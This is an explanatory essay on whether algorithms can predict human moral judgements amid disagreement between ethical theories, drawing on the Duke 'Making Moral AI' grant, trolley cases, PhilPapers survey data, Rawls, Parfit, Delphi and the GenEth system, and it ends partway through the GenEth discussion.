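# Can an algorithm predict human moral judgements when ethical theories disagree?

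## The question and the terms it uses

Moral judgement prediction is a field of research that spans computer science, psychology and philosophy. Researchers collect people's answers to moral questions, look for patterns in them, and build software that predicts how people will answer questions about new cases. OpenAI funded one such project, "Making Moral AI" at Duke University. Duke's article *For Duke Researchers, Internal Seed Funding Yields a Robust Harvest* reports that OpenAI awarded $1 million to develop algorithms that predict the moral judgements people make in medicine, law and business when morally relevant features of a case conflict.

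A morally relevant feature is any fact about a case that counts for or against one of the options, such as the number of people who will die, a promise somebody made, or how long a patient has waited. Prediction is easy when all the features favour the same option and becomes difficult when they favour different ones, for instance when a doctor can keep a promise to one patient only by letting another get worse.

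Duke University's *Making Moral AI*, the public record of the award, lists a research grant running from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026. Press reports give a shorter period. For example, *Predicting moral decisions*, an article from the German technology news outlet heise online, describes three years of funding for a professorship, ending in 2025. The difference in dates may reflect an extension, but that is a guess.

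The principal investigator is Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher with a chair in practical ethics, and eWeek, a trade publication, names Jana Schaich Borg of Duke's Social Science Research Institute as co-investigator. The two had worked on related questions for years with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Sinnott-Armstrong's faculty profile, Duke University's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*, lists a grant that began in 2015 for building ethics into AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded the project. Its summary describes a plan to collect morally relevant features, including promises, motives and intentions, from theories in moral philosophy, surveys in moral psychology and machine learning. The researchers then meant to weigh conflicting features using game theory and social choice theory, the mathematical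 study of how to turn many people's preferences into one choice.

The group wants its algorithms to serve as what Duke University calls a "moral GPS", an aid that would help people make better judgements, by their own standards as well as by those of moral traditions. The group has since published results, including studies of how people choose between patients who need a kidney.

Little of this was public when the grant drew press attention in November 2024. Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that he could not talk about the work. Reporters raised two different kinds of doubt. eWeek thought current technology was unlikely to grasp the nuances of moral judgement, especially where emotion matters. Researchers can test this doubt about capability by comparing an algorithm's forecasts with people's answers.

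The other doubt is whether there is anything definite to predict. TechCrunch objected that philosophers have argued over ethical theories for thousands of years without finding a universal framework. heise online made the point more mildly, saying it is hard to define morality precisely enough for an AI system to decide within its limits, since philosophers have debated what is moral for centuries. If the objection holds, more computing power or data will not help, because there is no agreed answer for the algorithm to predict.

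### Four theories and two trolley cases

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Four families of theory dominate the academic debate, and two invented cases show where they disagree. Philippa Foot introduced the first, the runaway tram, in 1967. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named it the trolley problem and devised the second, the footbridge version.

Both cases begin with a trolley that has lost its brakes and is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the switch case, a bystander can pull a lever that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. The bystander is too light to stop the trolley by jumping, and can stop it only by pushing the man in front of it, which will kill him. In both cases, one person dies if the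 bystander acts and five die if not, and everybody is assumed to know this.

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. On the simplest version of this view, the bystander ought to pull the lever and ought to push the man, since one death is less bad than five. A consequentialist who objects to the push has to point to another effect, such as the fear that would spread if people came to expect strangers to sacrifice them.

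Deontologists hold that duties and rights limit what a person may do, even to bring about a better outcome. Most of them permit pulling the lever but forbid the push. A common explanation is that pushing the man uses his body as the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect that the bystander foresees but does not need.

Virtue ethicists start from character. In a common version of their theory, the right act is the one that a person with virtues such as justice, courage and compassion would characteristically do in the circumstances. Many would expect such a person to pull the lever with regret and to reject the push as callous, but the theory has no formula that requires either answer.

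In T. M. Scanlon's influential version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. The man on the bridge has strong grounds for rejecting a principle that lets strangers use his body to stop the trolley. A principle that lets people divert an existing danger from five people to one is easier to defend, although contractualists disagree about how far numbers may count when each person's complaint must be considered separately.

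The theories disagree most sharply about the footbridge case. In the switch case, all four families usually reach the same verdict, though for different reasons. A person's theory is a clue to their verdict on a given case, but often an unreliable one. Thomson, whose arguments rest on rights, defended turning the trolley in 1985 and argued in 2008 that the bystander must not turn it. Some consequentialists judge an act by whether it fits the rules with the best effects, and they can condemn the push on the ground that a rule allowing it would do harm. Also, most people who answer questions about trolleys have never adopted a theory.

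### Judgements, predictors and two kinds of claim

A moral judgement, or verdict, is a person's view of whether an act is right, wrong or permissible, or of which of two options is morally better. "Pushing the man would be wrong" is a verdict. A verdict does not include the person's reasons, and two people can reach the same verdict for opposite reasons.

Moral judgements also differ from behaviour. A nurse may judge that she ought to report a colleague's mistake but keep quiet because she is afraid. An algorithm could predict her judgement correctly and still fail to predict what she does. Duke's description of the grant refers to judgements, while heise online wrote of predicting moral "decisions".

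A predictor is an algorithm that takes a description of a case and outputs the verdict that specified people would reach, or the spread of their verdicts. It might return "wrong" for one person, or "70 per cent will answer wrong" for a population. The question "How will people judge the footbridge case?" is incomplete until we specify which people, because one patient, the staff of a hospital and the adults of a country can judge it differently.

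*How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)* describes an earlier example, a Duke University project in which a team of faculty and students worked on kidney exchange. In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are a poor match for them swap donors with one another. The team asked people online which factors an algorithm should and should not consider when deciding who gets a kidney. They then wrote scenarios that varied those factors systematically, used machine learning to build an algorithm that predicts people's moral judgements, and tried it on a new set of scenarios. The new scenarios tested whether the algorithm could predict judgements, since one that only stored the answers it had received would fail on a case nobody had yet judged.

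The project also shows how easily people confuse descriptive claims, which are about what people do judge, with normative claims, which are about what they ought to do. "Most respondents think that a patient's age should count" is descriptive, while "a patient's age should count" is normative. They are easy to confuse because both use the word "should". A survey can establish the descriptive claim even if every respondent is mistaken about how to allocate kidneys. The normative claim needs an argument about age and fairness, and widespread agreement is not by itself such an argument.

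If the algorithm returns "wrong" for the footbridge case, the plain reading is a forecast that these people will judge pushing to be wrong, and that forecast can be checked. A user who reads the output as "do not push" has added a normative claim, which even a perfect record of forecasts would not justify.

### Three possible targets

A predictor's target is whatever its builders want its output to match. The three candidates are actual judgements, idealised judgements and the correct answer.

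An actual judgement is the verdict a person gives when presented with a case, based on what they know and feel at the time. An idealised judgement is the verdict the same person would give if they were better informed, clear-headed and free of certain biases that the algorithm's builders must specify. The Duke researchers had a reason to care about this difference before OpenAI's grant. Templeton World Charity Foundation's summary of *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, a project that began in 2018, lists ignorance, confusion and partiality as common distortions of moral judgement. Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong proposed algorithms as part of the remedy, but an algorithm that faithfully reproduced people's actual judgements would reproduce these distortions too.

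The correct answer to a moral question is what is right, whether or not anybody judges it so. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers in this sense, and some who think they do say the answers depend on what ideally placed people would judge. But anyone who says "most people used to accept this, and they were wrong" is using the idea of a correct answer.

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who need it, Ann and Ben. An administrator asks Maria, a member of the public, whether to give it to Ann, give it to Ben or draw lots. Maria chooses Ann because she believes Ben fell ill after carelessly refusing a vaccine. But Ben has a severe allergy, and his doctor advised him against vaccination. If Maria knew this and had time to think, she would choose Ben, because he is somewhat more likely to survive. Suppose also that this considered view is mistaken,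 because fairness requires the hospital to draw lots when both patients have a reasonable chance of recovery. Maria's actual judgement is then "Ann", her idealised judgement is "Ben" and the correct answer is "draw lots". A predictor that returned "Ann" would match her actual judgement but neither her idealised judgement nor the correct answer.

The targets also differ in how a researcher could check them. A researcher can find out Maria's actual judgement by asking her. The researcher can only approximate her idealised judgement, by correcting her false belief about Ben, giving her a day to reflect and asking again. Somebody still has to decide how much information is enough and which influences count as biases. A strict impartialist would count partiality as a bias, but someone who thinks a mother should put her own child first would not. Further questioning of Maria could not confirm the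 claim that fairness requires a lottery. Anyone defending that claim has to argue for it, which reopens the dispute between ethical theories.

Better information may not end that dispute. In the footbridge case, the description already specifies every relevant outcome, yet a well-informed consequentialist and a well-informed deontologist can still give opposite verdicts. These are their idealised judgements, and if there is one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. An idealised judgement therefore still belongs to a particular person or group, whereas the correct answer, on most accounts that accept one, is the same for everyone.

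The statements about the Duke project concern different things under these distinctions. The grant's stated aim, to predict human moral judgements, is most naturally read as being about actual judgements. A "moral GPS" that helps people judge better by their own standards would need to estimate their idealised judgements, because repeating Maria's choice to her would hardly improve it. The press objection is about the lack of an agreed framework for finding the correct answer.

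## Whether disagreement among ethical theories makes prediction incoherent

When reporters objected to the Duke grant that philosophers have never agreed on an ethical framework, they did not explain why this should matter to somebody who only wants to predict judgements. The argument they seem to have had in mind has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ethical theories conflict: they give opposite verdicts on some cases.
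2. Nobody has established that any one of the theories is correct.
3. An algorithm that predicts moral verdicts has to assume that one of the theories is correct.
4. Therefore the algorithm has no definite target.

The first two premises describe moral philosophy reasonably well. The claim that a predictor has to assume a theory is much more doubtful. Its truth depends on whether the predictor's builders want its output to match people's actual judgements, their idealised judgements or the correct answer.

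### The argument applied to each target

Maria, the member of the public in the ventilator example, chose Ann. Consequentialists and contractualists have no reason to disagree about that, even if they disagree about whether she chose well. A researcher who wants to forecast her answer to the next case needs her earlier answers, or those of people like her, but does not need to decide whether any of them is right. Pollsters likewise forecast elections without deciding which party deserves to win. When the aim is to predict actual judgements, then, the conflict between theories does not change what is being predicted, and the predictor does not have to assume a theory.

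Ethical theories can still give researchers hypotheses to test. If many people respond to the deontologists' distinction between means and side effects, a predictor that includes it will forecast better, even if the distinction has no moral importance. Researchers also have to make some choices that involve values, such as whom to ask and which questions to count as moral, but none of these choices amounts to accepting a general theory of what makes acts right.

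Defining an idealised judgement sometimes requires part of an ethical theory. Correcting Maria's false belief about Ben's vaccination does not, but deciding whether partiality is a bias does. "What Maria would answer with all bias removed" is therefore not a definite target. The builder can define one without making that decision by describing the conditions in plain terms, for example "what Maria would answer after a doctor had told her the facts and she had slept on it".

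The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes two uses of an imagined impartial viewpoint. David Hume used it to explain why people's moral judgements agree, while Kant and others used similar devices to assess and justify moral principles. Someone building an algorithm to predict idealised judgements needs only a hypothesis about what people would say from that viewpoint, which is something like Hume's use, and can leave open whether those answers should guide action.

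The argument has force when the algorithm is meant to give the correct answer. Labelling either verdict on the footbridge case correct means favouring some theories over others, and more survey data will not justify that choice. But the theories agree about many other cases. A developer who wants to classify torturing a child for amusement does not have to choose between consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and contractualism, because all four condemn it. The developer only has to assume that they are not all mistaken. Particularists, who deny that moral truth depends on general principles, would say that the developer needs no theory at all.

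The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Without an established theory, builders could not check a prediction about the footbridge against the correct answer. That is a serious defect, since nobody could tell a good predictor of this kind from a bad one. But a correct answer could still exist, just as every star had a definite distance from Earth in 1800, when nobody knew the distance to any star except the Sun. To show that there is no correct answer, the objector needs a further claim about the nature of morality, one that does not follow from disagreement between theories.

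### Disagreement about theories and disagreement about cases

The objection also conflates disagreement about theories with disagreement about verdicts. Moral philosophers often agree on a verdict but disagree about which theory explains it, just as two doctors can agree that a patient should have an operation but disagree about what caused the illness.

The best evidence comes from a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that they invited 7,685 academic philosophers and that 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, endorse several views or give another kind of answer. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

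| Question | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Which ethical theory? | Virtue ethics 37.0; deontology 32.1; consequentialism 30.6; other 18.2 |
| Switch case: what ought one do? | Switch 63.4; don't switch 13.3; other 23.4 |
| Footbridge case: what ought one do? | Don't push 56.0; push 22.0; other 22.0 |
| First-trimester abortion, no special circumstances | Permissible 81.7; impermissible 13.1; other 5.4 |
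| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1; permissible 17.7; other 7.1 |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible 48.0; only animal products 26.5; neither 18.4; other 9.9 |

No theory comes close to a majority. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because about 15 per cent of respondents combined two or more theories. If we count only respondents who endorsed a single theory, virtue ethics falls to 25.0 per cent, consequentialism to 21.4 and deontology to 19.7. The survey did not list contractualism as an option.

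Agreement about particular cases varies widely. More than four in five respondents judge early abortion permissible and three in four reject capital punishment, so philosophers who accept different theories must often reach the same verdict. They divide almost evenly on eating animals, between those who see nothing wrong with it and those who object to some or all of it. Inferring agreement about cases from agreement about theories would therefore underestimate agreement on abortion but be roughly accurate for eating animals.

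PhilPapers also breaks down the 22 per cent who gave some other answer to the footbridge question. The largest group, 8.6 per cent of all respondents, were undecided, and 4.4 per cent found the question too unclear. Only 4.9 per cent answered that there is no fact of the matter, which is the position the incoherence argument would need. Most of the people who know the dispute between theories best do not conclude from it that there is no fact of the matter, at least in this case.

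Philosophers' ethical theories are correlated with their verdicts on moral dilemmas. An essay in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a study by Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Those who identified as consequentialists endorsed sacrificing one person for several more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. The 2020 PhilPapers survey found the same pattern. In its cross-tabulation, 230 of the 482 respondents who accepted or leaned towards consequentialism (48 per cent) endorsed pushing the man, compared with 115 of the 845 who did not accept consequentialism (14 per cent).

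The association is clear, but a predictor that used it to make yes-or-no forecasts would do slightly worse than one that ignored theories. Suppose it forecasts that every consequentialist will endorse pushing and that nobody else will. It is right about 230 consequentialists and 730 others, or 960 of 1,327 respondents (72 per cent). A predictor that forecasts that nobody will endorse pushing is right 982 times (74 per cent). It does better because slightly more than half of the consequentialists did not endorse the act that the simplest version of their theory requires. (The 982 seem to include some undecided respondents, since only 975 people in the whole survey chose "don't push".) Knowing someone's theory would still improve a forecast stated as a probability, because 48 per cent of consequentialists endorsed pushing, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

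The survey is limited as evidence about human moral judgement because philosophers are an unusual group. Bourget and Chalmers also acknowledge that their respondents and questions are strongly biased towards the analytic tradition and the English language. But if theories do not determine the verdicts of people who study them for a living, they are unlikely to determine those of people who have never adopted one.

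### Rawls's decision procedure

John Rawls proposed a way of working on ethics that does not begin by choosing a theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he turned away from the then-influential attempt to analyse the meaning of moral concepts and tried to describe a general method of moral decision making. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, compared the task to inductive logic. People already make sensible judgements about how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory, and logicians try to find the principles behind those judgements. Rawls wanted to do the same for judgements about whose interests should come first when interests conflict.

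Rawls began by defining competent moral judges. They have at least normal intelligence, and they know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. They follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to change their minds and try to allow for their own prejudices. They can also imagine the interests of everyone involved and give each the care they would give their own. Rawls did not require them to accept particular moral principles, because he wanted to argue for principles on the ground that competent judges seem to follow them. That argument would be circular if following those principles were part of what made a judge competent.

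Next he selected some of these people's judgements, which he called considered judgements. Rawls set seven conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
- The case is a real conflict of interests. Hypothetical cases do not count, and ordinary cases that are not especially difficult are preferable.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
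- The judge feels certain of the judgement.
- The judgement is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have judged similar cases in the same way.
- The judge has not reached it by consciously applying a system of ethical principles.

The last condition guards against the same circularity. If a utilitarian calculates every answer from utilitarianism, the answers will always agree with the theory, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

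The final step is to find what Rawls called an explication, which is a set of principles that a competent person could apply to the same cases to reach judgements "identical, case by case" with the considered judgements. An explication is unsatisfactory if its principles contradict even one considered judgement or give no answer in that case. Rawls also wanted the principles to be few, and simple enough for a person of ordinary education to apply.

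Rawls offered a tentative set of seven principles for judging whether actions are just. One of them says that when people have equally strong claims to something and there is not enough for all of them, we should choose by an arbitrary but impartial method, such as seeing who draws the highest card. If Ann and Ben had equal claims to the ventilator, this principle would require drawing lots. If competent judges who dealt with real shortages consistently chose the younger patient instead, the principle would fail as an explication of their judgements.

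Like a predictor, an explication takes in the facts of a case and yields a verdict that certain people would give. But a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers might reproduce every considered judgement and still not be an explication, because nobody could apply it by hand. Rawls also said that an explication is not a theory of what causes people's judgements.

He thought the principles had to do more than reproduce judgements to be justified. They also had to win acceptance among competent judges after free discussion, help to resolve cases on which people were still divided, and sometimes lead people to give up a considered judgement that conflicted with them. Forecasting is therefore only part of his programme. It does not require anyone to settle in advance which theory is correct, so it avoids the third premise of the incoherence argument.

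In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues cite Rawls's 1951 paper as the framework for Delphi, an AI system they trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. They say Rawls proposed presenting a variety of scenarios to various people and looking for patterns in the answers. This description is loose, because Rawls set strict conditions on what the procedure could include. They trained Delphi on verdicts about written situations, some only a few words long, such as "killing a bear to please a child". Rawls would have excluded hypothetical cases like this one, as well as the trolley cases.

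### Whether the stability condition removes disagreement by selection

The stability condition looks suspicious. Rawls ruled that if a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the opposite way and the rest do not know, none of these judgements count as considered. A critic can object that he found agreement by excluding the cases on which judges disagree.

The survey figures give an idea of how much the condition might discard. If hypothetical cases were admissible and philosophers were competent judges, early abortion, with 82 per cent on one side, might pass, but the footbridge case, at 56 to 22 with the rest uncommitted, probably would not. The switch case falls in between, and Rawls's requirement that stability hold "by and large" does not set a threshold.

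Philosophers' judgements also vary with context and over time more than one might expect from experts. Bourget and Chalmers found that, among philosophers who would not push the man, 83.6 per cent of those who chose an answer to the switch case would pull the lever when that case came first. Only 67.1 per cent would when the footbridge case came first. Among philosophers who took part in both the 2009 and the 2020 survey, the share in favour of switching fell from 74.8 to 67.4 per cent. Bourget and Chalmers caution that the order effect for this pair of questions was unusually strong, so other judgements may be steadier.

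So the condition does remove disagreement by selection, and whether that is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. Rawls was looking for evidence about which principles are reasonable, and he thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgement that competent people dispute, so excluding such judgements suited his purpose. But agreement among the remaining judgements is not evidence of how far people agree overall. To use the condition fairly, a researcher could report the proportion of judgements it excludes. If only 10 per cent of judgements about kidney allocation survived, even a perfect explication of them would leave most real disputes on the subject unaddressed.

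Agreement on each of a thousand selected cases does not guarantee that a short list of principles will fit them all, or that principles drawn from settled cases will give acceptable answers in disputed ones. Rawls admitted that he could not know whether a comprehensive explication exists. When critics pointed out that moral codes vary between times and places, he replied that the variation was not decisive and that only producing an explication that passed his tests would settle the matter. This is a fair answer to the claim that the search must fail, but it gives little reason to expect success.

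### Reflective equilibrium

The idea that principles can lead people to give up their judgements became central to Rawls's later method, which he named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Jiang and colleagues describe the method as working from judgements up to principles and from principles back down to judgements.

Suppose Leila believes that one should always act so that fewer people die. She judges that the bystander should pull the lever but should not push the man. Her principle conflicts with her second judgement, so she has to revise one of them. She might conclude that her objection to pushing was only squeamishness about physical contact, or she might keep the judgement and change the principle so that it forbids using a person's body as a means of saving others. To test the new principle, she imagines a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth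 for his organs. The principle forbids the killing, and she agrees that it is wrong, so she becomes more confident in the principle. She goes on comparing and revising until her principles and judgements fit together. Philosophers call the result wide reflective equilibrium if she has also considered rival theories and the arguments for them.

Peter Singer and Richard Brandt both objected that this process may only make prejudices consistent. If Leila starts with judgements she absorbed from an unjust society, making them coherent will not make them right. Defenders answer that any judgement can be revised and that every inquiry has to begin from what the inquirer already believes. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open the possibility that Omar, who starts with the same beliefs as Leila, keeps the original principle and decides that pushing is right after all, in which case both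 would be in equilibrium.

Reflective equilibrium is one way to define an idealised judgement for an algorithm to predict. It is harder to predict than an actual judgement because it depends on how the person would revise their views under argument. Researchers could study these revisions by showing people a conflict between a principle and a judgement and recording which one they give up. Rawls described such a conflict in 1951. He wrote that people often blame someone for a trait that person could not have avoided even if they had chosen to. When shown that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, he said, people frequently decide that their judgement was mistaken and accept the rule. He offered no data, but his claim can be tested.

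### Realism, relativism and expressivism

Rawls thought his method could proceed whatever caused people's considered judgements, whether intuitions of a special kind of moral property or emotional attitudes with ordinary psychological and social causes. Anyone predicting people's actual judgements can be equally neutral about their causes. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, matters much more for determining the correct answer.

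Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks of them. If they are right, the footbridge question may have a correct answer that philosophers have not yet established. A predictor of correct answers would then have a definite target, though its builders would have no agreed way to check its output. Bourget and Chalmers found that 62.1 per cent of the philosophers they surveyed accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1 per cent towards anti-realism. Most therefore favoured a view that allows a definite target to exist without an established theory, although majority support cannot show that the view is true.

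Moral relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to the standards of a person or a society. On their view, the question "What is the correct answer?" is incomplete until somebody specifies whose standards apply. Pushing may be wrong by one society's standards and permissible by another's, without contradiction. The builders then have many definite targets and must choose among them. Relativism still allows for mistaken judgements, because people can misapply their own standards, as Maria did when she penalised Ben for a refusal that his doctor had advised.

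Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, or plans about how to act, and do not primarily describe facts. A person who judges pushing wrong is, roughly, against it. Attitudes show in what people say and do, so researchers can forecast them as they forecast tastes or votes. Simon Blackburn and other expressivists argue that they can still call moral claims true or false, but that doing so means taking a moral stand. A builder who accepts this view cannot treat moral correctness as another quantity to measure, because calling an output morally correct means endorsing it.

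Error theorists go further and hold that ordinary moral claims are all false, because they refer to moral properties that do not exist. They can still predict moral judgements, just as an atheist who knows a priest well can predict which acts the priest will call sins. When Bourget and Chalmers asked a more detailed question in the 2020 survey, 5.3 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards error theory, 10.6 per cent expressivism and 20.8 per cent constructivism. Constructivists hold that moral truth depends in some way on the standpoint or reasoning of suitably placed agents, so for them the correct answer may be the same as a carefully specified idealised judgement.

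### Parfit's claim that the best theories converge

Derek Parfit disputed the incoherence argument's premise that ethical theories disagree, although he was not writing about algorithms. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that supporters of Kantian ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and rule consequentialism had been climbing the same mountain on different sides, because he argued that the best versions of these theories agree about which acts are wrong.

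Parfit's argument starts from his revision of a Kantian formula, which says that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Some people would be worse off under these principles, but Parfit argued that their personal reasons would not be strong enough to make the choice irrational. For any other principles, he argued, some people would lack sufficient reason to choose them. So the principles that everyone could rationally choose are the ones that rule consequentialists favour. He also argued that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, which is the test in Scanlon's contractualism. If he is right, three theories that many textbooks present as rivals support the same principles.

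Even if the attempt to show convergence succeeded completely, much of the conflict would remain. The convergence leaves out act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results and are the most likely to endorse pushing the man. It also leaves out virtue ethicists, although more philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured virtue ethics than either of the other two theories listed.

It is also doubtful that Parfit reconciles the three theories without changing them. In Scanlon's version of contractualism, each person objects only on their own behalf, and several people's smaller complaints cannot be added together to outweigh one person's larger complaint. Parfit argued that Scanlon should drop this restriction. Contractualists who consider it essential will say that Parfit has reconciled consequentialism with a different theory. In a commentary published with the book, Susan Wolf made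 a related criticism, doubting that the traditions converge on a single theory. She thought that each captures values which a unified theory might lose.

Agreeing on a formula would not settle the footbridge case. Someone would still have to work out which principles would have the best results if everyone accepted them, and whether those principles permit pushing. Two people who accept Parfit's conclusion can disagree about that, as rule consequentialists already do. His argument therefore weakens but does not refute the premise that ethical theories conflict.

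### Whether "moral judgement" names one kind of thing

The incoherence argument fails against actual judgements because people make them whichever theory is right. A different worry about predicting these judgements comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who leads the Duke project, and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley. In "Are Moral Judgments Unified?" (2014), they asked whether the judgements we call moral have anything in common that sets them apart from other judgements. If they do not, predicting human moral judgements may be like predicting the behaviour of white things, where what we learn about snow is little help with milk or polar bears.

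Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley considered six features that might unify moral judgements: their content, how they feel, their force, their form, their function and the brain mechanisms behind them. They concluded that none does. Content is the most natural candidate. Many moral judgements concern harm, but people also condemn acts they believe harm nobody, such as secretly breaking a promise to someone who has died. Stretching "harm" to cover the broken promise makes the claim that all moral judgements concern harm nearly empty. Feelings also vary between moral judgements. One person may condemn a murder with horror and a tax dodge with no particular emotion, and both are moral judgements in the ordinary sense. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley recommended that scientists divide moral judgements into smaller, carefully defined groups and study those.

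Jiang and colleagues deliberately built Delphi to cover both moral and social norms, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between them. Delphi labels killing a bear to please a child "wrong", throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meat ball "rude". In ordinary usage these are three kinds of criticism. Someone who tells a guest that throwing food is rude is not accusing the guest of something as bad as cruelty to animals.

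People can give different kinds of verdict on the same case. The 2020 survey asked what one ought to do in the switch case, and PhilPapers records that 63 respondents wrote in an answer. Nine of them used the word "permissible". If a philosopher thinks that the bystander may pull the lever but does not have to, neither "switch" nor "don't switch" expresses that view. A predictor trained on answers to "What ought one do?" might wrongly predict that philosopher's answer to "Is it wrong to switch?"

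Disagreement among ethical theories does not make prediction incoherent. Weather forecasting is coherent even though forecasters use different methods to predict rain, wind and fog. Someone building an algorithm can specify a kind of case and a question, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and then look for regularities in people's answers. But the builder can't assume that those regularities hold for other kinds of case. The Duke grant covers medicine, law and business, and people may weigh different features in each. If Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley are right, accurate forecasts about kidneys would give little reason to trust the same algorithm to predict judgements about promises to the dead.

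## Starting from an ethical theory or from examples

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, distinguish top-down from bottom-up methods for predicting moral judgements. In a top-down method, programmers write down general moral principles and the algorithm applies them to the facts of a case. In a bottom-up method, the algorithm is given many cases with people's verdicts and learns to predict the verdicts from the cases. Hybrid methods combine the two, for instance by taking a list of morally relevant features from ethical theory and learning from verdicts how much weight to give each one.

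### From a principle to a verdict

The rule "Keep your promises unless breaking one would prevent much greater harm" may not be specific enough to program. Suppose a surgeon tells Priya on Monday that she is next in line for a kidney. On Tuesday a kidney arrives that would suit both Priya and Tom, who is sicker. The rule leaves unclear whether giving the kidney to Tom would be wrong.

Before applying the principle, somebody has to decide whether the surgeon made a promise on Monday by saying "you are next". If it was a promise, giving the kidney to Tom breaks it, but if the surgeon was only reporting the waiting list, the principle does not apply. Two people who both accept the principle may disagree about which description is right, and they cannot use the principle to settle it.

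Suppose it was a promise. The surgeon then has a duty to keep it as well as a duty to help the patient in greatest need, and the program has to weigh the two. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, published a list of seven basic duties in 1930, among them keeping promises, justice and doing good. He held that any of them can give way to a stronger one in a particular case, but he had no formula for working out which is stronger. A program that contained only Ross's list could not decide between the surgeon's two duties.

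Applying "much greater harm" also requires forecasting how long Priya and Tom could each survive on dialysis and whether other patients will stop trusting surgeons. A consequentialist program needs far more information, because it has to compare the long-run effects of each option on everybody. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that anyone could obtain this information or that a computer could process it. The programmers could consider only the two patients over five years, but they would then need to justify that limit.

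An absolute rule such as "never lie" is relatively easy to program because it doesn't require weighing competing considerations. Kant seems to have held that lying is wrong even when only a lie will save a friend from an assassin. Most people disagree, so a program that followed the rule would predict their judgements badly.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem with top-down methods is choosing the principles, since rival theorists want different ones. A researcher who wants to predict people's actual judgements can program several principles and keep the one that predicts best. But even that principle may predict poorly, just as the simplest form of consequentialism poorly predicts consequentialists' own verdicts on the footbridge case.

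### GenEth: learning a principle from agreed cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to build systems that learn from examples how to weigh duties. Their earlier system, *MedEthEx*, took its duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics and learned from cases what to do when those duties conflict. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general system that starts without a list of duties. An ethicist enters cases, each with the verdict that ethicists agree on, and supplies the duties in the process.

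GenEth represents an action as a row of whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means the action violates it. The further the number is from zero, the greater the degree. To compare two actions, the system subtracts one row from the other. In one of the Andersons' examples, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane and the car's computer can take over. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1 and 1. Subtracting the second row from the first gives 2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

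The Andersons entered six driving cases. The table shows how much better or worse the preferred action does on each duty than the alternative.

| Case | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver steers round an object into a clear lane | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
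| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit without excuse | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth then looks for a rule that accepts all six rows and rejects the same rows with their signs reversed, since those would favour the wrong action. It begins with a rule that accepts everything and raises the minimum score on each duty until the rule rejects the reversed rows. If this also shuts out a genuine case, the system adds an alternative clause to let it back in. From the six cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

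- It does better on staying in lane.
- It does better on preventing a collision.
- It does better on preventing harm to people.
- It does better on keeping to the speed limit and is at most one step worse on preventing harm.
- It is at most one step worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

The rule correctly leaves the driver in control on the drive to hospital. Taking control would do better on speed but two steps worse on preventing harm, so it fails the fourth condition. An engineer can trace any output back to a condition like this, and then to the cases that produced the condition.

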